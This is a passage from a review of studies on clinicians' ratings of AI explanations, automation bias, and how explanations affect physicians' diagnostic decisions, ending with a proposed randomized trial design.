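| TRIAGE, evidence for one outcome | 4.43 | 4.32 | 3.93 | 43.1 |
| TRIAGE, evidence for both outcomes | 4.55 | 4.35 | 4.55 | 59.0 |

The clinicians rated the post-hoc explanations lowest, especially for helpfulness. These explanations list influential measurements, and the reader has to work out how the measurements relate to each other and to the patient's illness. GPT-5.1 received the highest ratings, and its explanations were retrofitted chain-of-thought. A model can therefore get high ratings without being trained to explain its predictions, at least if it is much larger than the model that was. The ratings are also a poor guide to which model a hospital should trust,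 because GPT-5.1 predicted worse than STraTS, which had the lowest-rated explanations but was almost as accurate as TRIAGE.

Physicians rated TRIAGE's explanations 0.62 points more helpful when they included evidence for both outcomes, while ratings of consistency and correctness did not change significantly. A doctor can use the opposing evidence to see what the model considered and whether it gave a worrying finding too little weight. This comparison is fairer than most because both versions started from the same model and learned from the same collection of rationales, but the version that gave evidence for both outcomes had probably also gone through reinforcement learning, while the other had not.

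A post-hoc explanation can get a low rating for medical correctness and still describe the model accurately. For one patient who survived, the attributions showed full consciousness as a bad sign, and for another who died, they showed a very high white blood cell count as a good sign. Integrated gradients may have misrepresented STraTS, or STraTS may have used these measurements in a medically strange way. If STraTS did, the explanation revealed a fault that the hospital would want to know about.

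Rewriting attributions can make them more readable without changing the predictor. *TRIAGE* had GPT-5.1 rewrite the STraTS attributions as an account of the patient's condition over time. On a ten-point scale for clinical reasoning, LLM judges gave the original attributions 4.0, the rewritten ones 6.7 and TRIAGE's explanations 7.7, so rewriting closed nearly three-quarters of the gap. But GPT-5.1 can add medical links that STraTS never used, which would make the explanation more plausible and less faithful. GPT-5.1 was also one of the three judges, and the clinicians did not rate the rewritten version.

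To test faithfulness, the researchers erased the measurements that TRIAGE's rationales cited. This changed the model's predictions much more than erasing the same number of randomly chosen measurements. They report no such test for GPT-5.1's explanations, so it is unclear whether the explanations that clinicians rated highest were also the most faithful.

### Agreement between raters

A preference is more convincing if different physicians share it. *TRIAGE* measured agreement between physicians by intraclass correlation, which is 1 if two raters give identical scores and around 0 if their scores are unrelated. The correlation was 0.61 for helpfulness, 0.35 for consistency and 0.11 for correctness.

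One clinician gave full marks for correctness to 105 of the 120 explanations, which left little variation for the other's scores to match. The low agreement figure for correctness therefore doesn't mean that the two constantly contradicted each other. Another measure of agreement, less sensitive to lopsided ratings, gave 0.59. But a rater who gives nearly everything full marks can't help much in deciding which explanations are more correct, so the small differences in correctness between GPT-5.1 and the two versions of TRIAGE are weak evidence.

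The two clinicians also differed in strictness, with average scores of 3.7 and 4.5. Adjusting for this did not change the ranking of the four kinds of explanation. GPT-5.1's advantage over TRIAGE came entirely from one clinician's ratings. Both clinicians found the evidence for two outcomes more helpful than the evidence for one, but the difference was 0.93 points for one clinician and 0.30 for the other, which was not significant.

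The average ratings for DeepMedix-R1 don't show that the physicians disagreed about correctness. Zhu and colleagues divided the four physicians into two groups, and each group rated all 210 cases. The table shows the results in percent.

| Criterion | Group 1: Qwen | Group 1: DeepMedix-R1 | Group 2: Qwen | Group 2: DeepMedix-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant steps | 93.1 | 93.2 | 99.0 | 98.9 |
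| Correct steps | 76.2 | 70.1 | 74.4 | 79.9 |
| Complete reasoning | 62.2 | 76.5 | 92.4 | 95.4 |
| Preferred overall | 26.2 | 73.8 | 25.5 | 74.5 |

On average, 75% of each model's reasoning steps were correct. The first group of physicians found more errors in DeepMedix-R1's reasoning than in Qwen's, while the second group found the opposite. The first group still preferred DeepMedix-R1 by a wide margin. Its physicians may have cared more about completeness or detail than about the number of errors, or the errors may have been minor.

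Zhu and colleagues call the agreement between the groups relatively high, at 71% for overall preference and 92% for relevance. These figures seem to be the share of cases where the groups' labels matched, without correction for chance. If each group had chosen DeepMedix-R1 in a random 74% of cases, they would have agreed 62% of the time, so the kappa for overall preference is only about 0.24. For relevance, chance alone would produce 92% agreement. Both groups generally preferred DeepMedix-R1, but they often disagreed about which cases it had handled better.

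The figures for Deep-DxSearch have the same weakness. The three physicians rated its full reasoning on 110 further cases, and Zheng and colleagues report positive agreement of 95.5% to 99.7%, counting scores of 3 and 4 out of 4 as positive. If two physicians each approved a random 97% of cases, their positive agreement would also be 97%, so high positive agreement mainly shows that the physicians approved of nearly everything.

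The physicians also classified 942 steps from these cases. They judged 99.3% of the reasoning steps and 98.8% of the guideline searches valid or helpful, but found only 66.7% of the complete cases free of invented facts. The errors may have been concentrated in other kinds of steps, or the physicians may have been stricter when they read a case as a whole. Many explanations could also contain an error even when a very high proportion of steps are valid.

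Wang and colleagues had both raters assess 55 of the 115 cases, but the paper prints only symbols where the kappa values should be. The reported kappa for Dr. Assistant is 0.955, which is remarkably high for physicians from fields as different as surgery and traditional Chinese medicine. The two experts in the audit of distilled medical reasoning reached only 0.56. Many of the choices for Dr. Assistant may have been easy because physicians were supposed to reject irrelevant replies first. Choosing between two replies is also easier than checking each medical claim.

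LLM judges may not solve the problem of scarce or inconsistent raters. *TRIAGE* first gave three language models the clinicians' scoring guide, but the models' scores hardly distinguished between methods. With a different guide, the models agreed with the clinicians on helpfulness in all 30 cases. That test compared TRIAGE only with the unedited attributions, which the clinicians had rated far lower, so it doesn't show that the models could detect the smaller differences between the other explanations.

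### Satisfaction and the quality of evidence

Physicians can be satisfied with an answer even when much of its supporting evidence doesn't exist. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians at an Israeli hospital to rate answers to real questions about treating their patients. In the first stage, the physicians put 25 questions to GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and OpenEvidence, a system designed for medicine, and knew which model had answered. In the second, they submitted 25 new questions and received four answers to each without knowing where each answer came from. Three came from the same models and one from a human researcher who had searched the literature by hand.

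The median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both stages. A researcher who did not know the source of the answers or the physicians' ratings then checked the citations. About 65% of the works that o1 cited did not exist, whereas OpenEvidence invented none. Physicians were nevertheless no less satisfied with o1. Across all three models, satisfaction correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the relevance of the citations and the standing of the journals. Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, as one explanation. A simpler possibility is that the physicians judged the text and did not look up the references.

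The ratings were somewhat sensitive to quality. In the blinded stage, physicians rated the human researcher's answers higher than the models' for reliability, new information and clarity, although the difference in overall satisfaction was not significant. With only 25 pairs of answers, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about half a point on the five-point scale, assuming a standard deviation of one point. Ben Shitrit and colleagues did not assess clinical accuracy, so an answer with invented citations may still have contained good advice.

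These were answers to clinical questions rather than explanations of predictions, but explanations can contain similar errors. One TRIAGE rationale cited normal troponin (a marker of heart damage) as a reason to expect survival, although the patient's record contained no troponin measurement. The claim is plausible, so a doctor would have to search the record for the missing value to notice the error. GPT-5.1, as a judge, found serious errors of this kind in 1.3% of 1,000 rationales.

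Researchers could find out how carefully physicians check explanations by planting errors in some of them, as others have done to test LLM judges. If an explanation cited a fever that the patient did not have and its ratings stayed the same, the ratings would be measuring style more than accuracy. Reporting ratings separately for right and wrong predictions would also help, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong prediction is dangerous but raises the average rating as much as one for a right prediction.

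Satisfaction also depends on who reads the explanation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a news report on a study of clinical scenarios. In the study, physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led to a different result. For the earache, a mechanism might be inflammation of the middle ear, and a counterfactual might be that the caller could have stayed at home if ibuprofen had relieved the pain. A model trained only on physicians' preferences might therefore produce explanations that suit patients less well.

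## Experiments and field studies of physicians' decisions

An explanation that physicians rate highly can still lead them to a worse decision, so some researchers measure the decisions themselves. Suppose a nurse would tell a caller with an earache to see a doctor within four hours, but a triage model wrongly recommends home care. A good explanation would help the nurse notice the model's mistake. It would also help the nurse correct the decision if the nurse had wrongly favored home care and the model recommended a doctor.

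Overall accuracy can hide the difference between these two cases. If a model is right 90% of the time and doctors working alone are right 70% of the time, an explanation that persuades them to follow every recommendation raises their accuracy to 90% without helping them catch any of the model's errors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier research that almost all kinds of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but don't necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong.

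### Citations and wrong advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured the two cases separately in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers a question about skin disease and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions unaided. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether the cited sources supported it, and could revise their own.

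The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table covers only the decisions where CORA's advice could have changed whether the physician was right. The first column covers the 171 decisions where the physician was initially wrong and CORA was right, and the second covers the 48 where the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong.

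| Physician's view of the sources | Accepted right advice (%) | Rejected wrong advice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| At least one source supports the answer | 76.9 | 34.8 |
| No source supports the answer | 34.0 | 92.0 |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Relying on sources was still sensible overall, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source, compared with 65.8% of the others.

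The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign good and bad sources. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The 34.8% figure also comes from only 23 decisions and has a confidence interval of 17 to 53%.

### Four kinds of support for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomized the format of the explanation in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, for 2,020 assessments. Every case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group worked without a language model. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short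 justifications, or a chain-of-thought leading to one diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy (%) | Radiologists' gain over no support (points) | Followed right advice (%) | Followed wrong advice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75 | 5.0 | 81–90 | 25–31 |
| Five diagnoses | 65 | 2.5 | 75–88 | 63–80 |
| Chain-of-thought | 80 | 12.2 | 91–94 | 30 |

(For the list of five, the accuracy and the last two columns refer to the diagnosis at the top. The correct diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 80% of cases. The ranges separate cases where GPT-4's explanation was right from cases where it was wrong.)

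Radiologists given chain-of-thought support did best, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those with no support (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points higher than those given a single diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than those given five diagnoses. Radiologists given one or five diagnoses did not do significantly better than those with no support.

The chain-of-thought was retrofitted, since the researchers only prompted GPT-4 for it. The result shows that written reasoning can help radiologists, but not that a joint objective would produce more helpful reasoning. The experiment also did not test whether the reasoning reflected how GPT-4 reached its diagnoses.

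Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists judging GPT-4's advice better when they could follow its steps. The last column supports this only when chain-of-thought is compared with the list of five. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with chain-of-thought as with a single diagnosis, which came with almost no explanation. Whether the reasoning was correct also made little difference. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists with chain-of-thought followed it in 90.8% of cases if the explanation was also right and in 94.0% if the explanation was wrong. If they had been checking each step, they would probably have followed the diagnosis less often when the explanation was wrong.

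Some of the gain may come from better advice, since GPT-4 solved one more case out of 20 with chain-of-thought than with a single diagnosis. Chain-of-thought still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the three formats were all right or all wrong, chain-of-thought had no significant effect. The published percentages fit a subset of just 8 cases, on which radiologists were 94% accurate with chain-of-thought and 96% accurate with the list of five. GPT-4 was probably right on all 8, because radiologists followed its wrong diagnoses too often to have scored this high otherwise. This check therefore can't show whether chain-of-thought helps when the advice is wrong.

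The radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, but their accuracy differed by up to 9.7 points between formats, a difference that a satisfaction survey would have missed. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists, so the simplest way to score well in this experiment was to copy its answers. Copying would be a poor strategy in a hospital whose model is less accurate than its doctors.

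### Explanations of skin lesions

Persuasive text did more harm in an experiment with people without medical training. Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs (*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026). An image classifier gave each person 10 right predictions and 2 wrong ones. Participants saw the prediction alone, or with a heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V. All the explanations were post-hoc, and GPT-4V wrote its text to fit the classifier's prediction.

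The table shows the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, after they received the classifier's help.

| Explanation | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prediction and confidence only) | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written text gave the best overall result only because the classifier was usually right. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$, the effect of adding text to a bare prediction is

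$$4.8\,a-6.5\,(1-a)$$

where 4.8 is the extra gain from text when the classifier is right and 6.5 the extra loss when it is wrong. At the accuracy in the experiment, 83.3%, text adds 2.9 points. Below about 58% it would do more harm than good, assuming that people reacted to it in the same way.

The explanations rarely described features that were not in the photograph. More often, they described an ambiguous feature in a way that fit the prediction. For one unusual but harmless mole that the classifier had called a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Participants were more willing to trust written text than heatmaps or similar images when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

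A second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. They were right 11.5% of the time without help, and a classifier that was right in about 79% of cases raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Physicians gained 25.8 points from the prediction alone and 17.7 points when it came with written text, though the difference was not significant. The text did raise the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy to 0.49, compared with 0.08 without help.

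Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. Accuracy also doesn't change when a physician follows bad advice by replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the classifier's wrong one. There is better evidence for the role of expertise in the results from 320 medical students, who did the same task and relied on the classifier more than the physicians did.

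The physicians' accuracy also depended more on the classifier's when they saw its prediction before making their own diagnosis. Xu and colleagues measured the share of participants who were right only in cases where the classifier was right. With written text, this share was 19 percentage points higher among physicians who saw the prediction first. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Spitzer and colleagues lean toward showing the AI's suggestion first, citing a trial in which suggestions improved diagnoses only if doctors received them before forming a hypothesis. Both could be right, since early advice has more influence whether it is good or bad.

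Other trials have found that physicians can be misled on tasks closer to their daily work. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes one with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT about six invented patients, and those whose version contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 medical students. Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

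### Trust and correctness

One proposed safeguard is to make explanations easier to check. Atomic fact-checking splits a model's recommendation into single claims and links each to a passage in a medical guideline. For the earache, one claim might be that ibuprofen is a suitable first treatment, and another that the patient should see a doctor within hours if treatment does not relieve severe pain. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) developed and validated the method for medical questions in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*.

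*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) tested atomic fact-checking in a randomized trial on cancer treatment. In 7,476 ratings from 356 clinicians, the share expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. The effect was 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for traditional ways of making a recommendation transparent.

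More trust is useful only if clinicians place it in correct recommendations. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are correct and 20 are wrong, and trust rises from 26.9% to 66.5% for both kinds. Clinicians then trust 53 correct recommendations instead of 22, but also 13 wrong ones instead of 5, so they are no better at telling the two apart. If the method worked as intended, trust would rise for the 80 and fall for the 20. Average trust over all 100 isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

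Linking each claim to a source may help somewhat, because a clinician can compare a single claim with a guideline more easily than a whole paragraph. But a recommendation can be wrong even if each of its claims matches a guideline, for example because it leaves out the patient's kidney disease. The dermatologists' experience with CORA suggests that links to sources could then make clinicians more likely to accept the error.

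### Reasoning traces in a primary care clinic

In most experiments, participants do little besides read the material they are given. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) followed 100 patients at a Boston clinic who chatted with Google's AMIE system up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE runs on Gemini 2.5, a reasoning model, with no additional medical training. Prompts guide it through the interview, and between messages it writes reasoning traces and keeps a list of possible diagnoses.

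Before the appointment, the physicians received the conversation, a summary of it and the possible diagnoses that AMIE had given the patient, but not these traces. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), physicians reported that they had not had a chance to look at what they had been sent. The share across all patients could differ, because physicians returned surveys for only 61% of them.

Fewer physicians would probably read a full trace, because AMIE writes new reasoning throughout a conversation. An explanation that improves decisions by 10 points among physicians who read it would improve them by only 7.3 points overall if 27% did not read it.

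The traces were more useful to the researchers, who had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the diagnoses and their probabilities after each message and compare them with the final diagnosis. This let them follow how AMIE's accuracy and confidence changed during a conversation, which the finished summary could not show. A hospital could use traces in the same way to investigate errors, although the traces may leave out the real cause.

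AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Evaluators who did not know the source rated AMIE's lists about as highly as the physicians' own, but preferred the physicians' treatment plans for practicality and cost. These ratings don't show whether AMIE changed any decisions, because there was no comparison group of patients without AMIE and the physicians could read its suggestions before making their own diagnoses.

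### A trial of joint and post-hoc explanations

None of these studies compares the effects of jointly trained and post-hoc explanations on physicians' decisions. Xu and colleagues tested only post-hoc explanations, and Spitzer and colleagues tested only prompted ones. The closest comparison found so far is in *TRIAGE*, but it consists of ratings by two clinicians.

A suitable trial could use one jointly trained triage model and assign physicians at random to see one of the following:

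- the model's recommendation alone;
- the recommendation and the rationale that the model wrote for it;
- the recommendation and a rationale from a separate model, trained afterwards on the same reference rationales while the triage model stayed fixed;
- the recommendation and the words in the note with the highest Shapley credits.

Every group would see the same recommendations, so any difference in their decisions would come from the explanations. The two kinds of written rationale would also be similar in style and length, to separate the effect of joint training from the appeal of fluent text. A further group could use a triage model trained only on labels, with post-hoc explanations. That comparison couldn't separate the effect of better predictions from the effect of better explanations, but it is closer to the choice a hospital makes when buying a system.

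Physicians would record a decision before seeing the advice and could then revise their decision, as in the CORA experiment. The two main outcomes would be how often they accept correct advice after a wrong first decision and how often they reject wrong advice after a correct first decision.

A good model rarely gives wrong advice, so the trial would need to include more of it than physicians normally see. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers planted serious errors in three of six cases. The model's own mistakes would be better than planted ones for comparing training methods, because a rationale that a researcher writes for an invented error may be easier or harder to recognize as wrong than one the model writes for its own error.

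The number of physicians depends mostly on the second outcome. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rejection of wrong advice from $p_1=0.65$ to $p_2=0.75$, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}\approx 325$$

decisions in which the physician is right at first and the model is wrong. In the CORA experiment, only 48 of 736 decisions were of this kind. At that rate, each group would have to make about 5,000 decisions. If half the cases came with wrong advice and physicians were initially right on half of those, 1,300 would be enough, or 65 physicians with 20 cases each. The real number would be somewhat higher, because decisions by the same physician tend to be similar. Physicians might also grow suspicious of a model that is wrong half the time, so the results would need confirming at a realistic error rate.

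Some of the model's mistakes should come from a known shortcut. In a version of the trial for radiologists, the shortcut could be the metal mark on X-rays. The trial could test whether radiologists notice a false statement about the lungs in a jointly trained rationale, whether they understand an attribution map that highlights the mark, and which explanation makes them more likely to reject the model's diagnosis.
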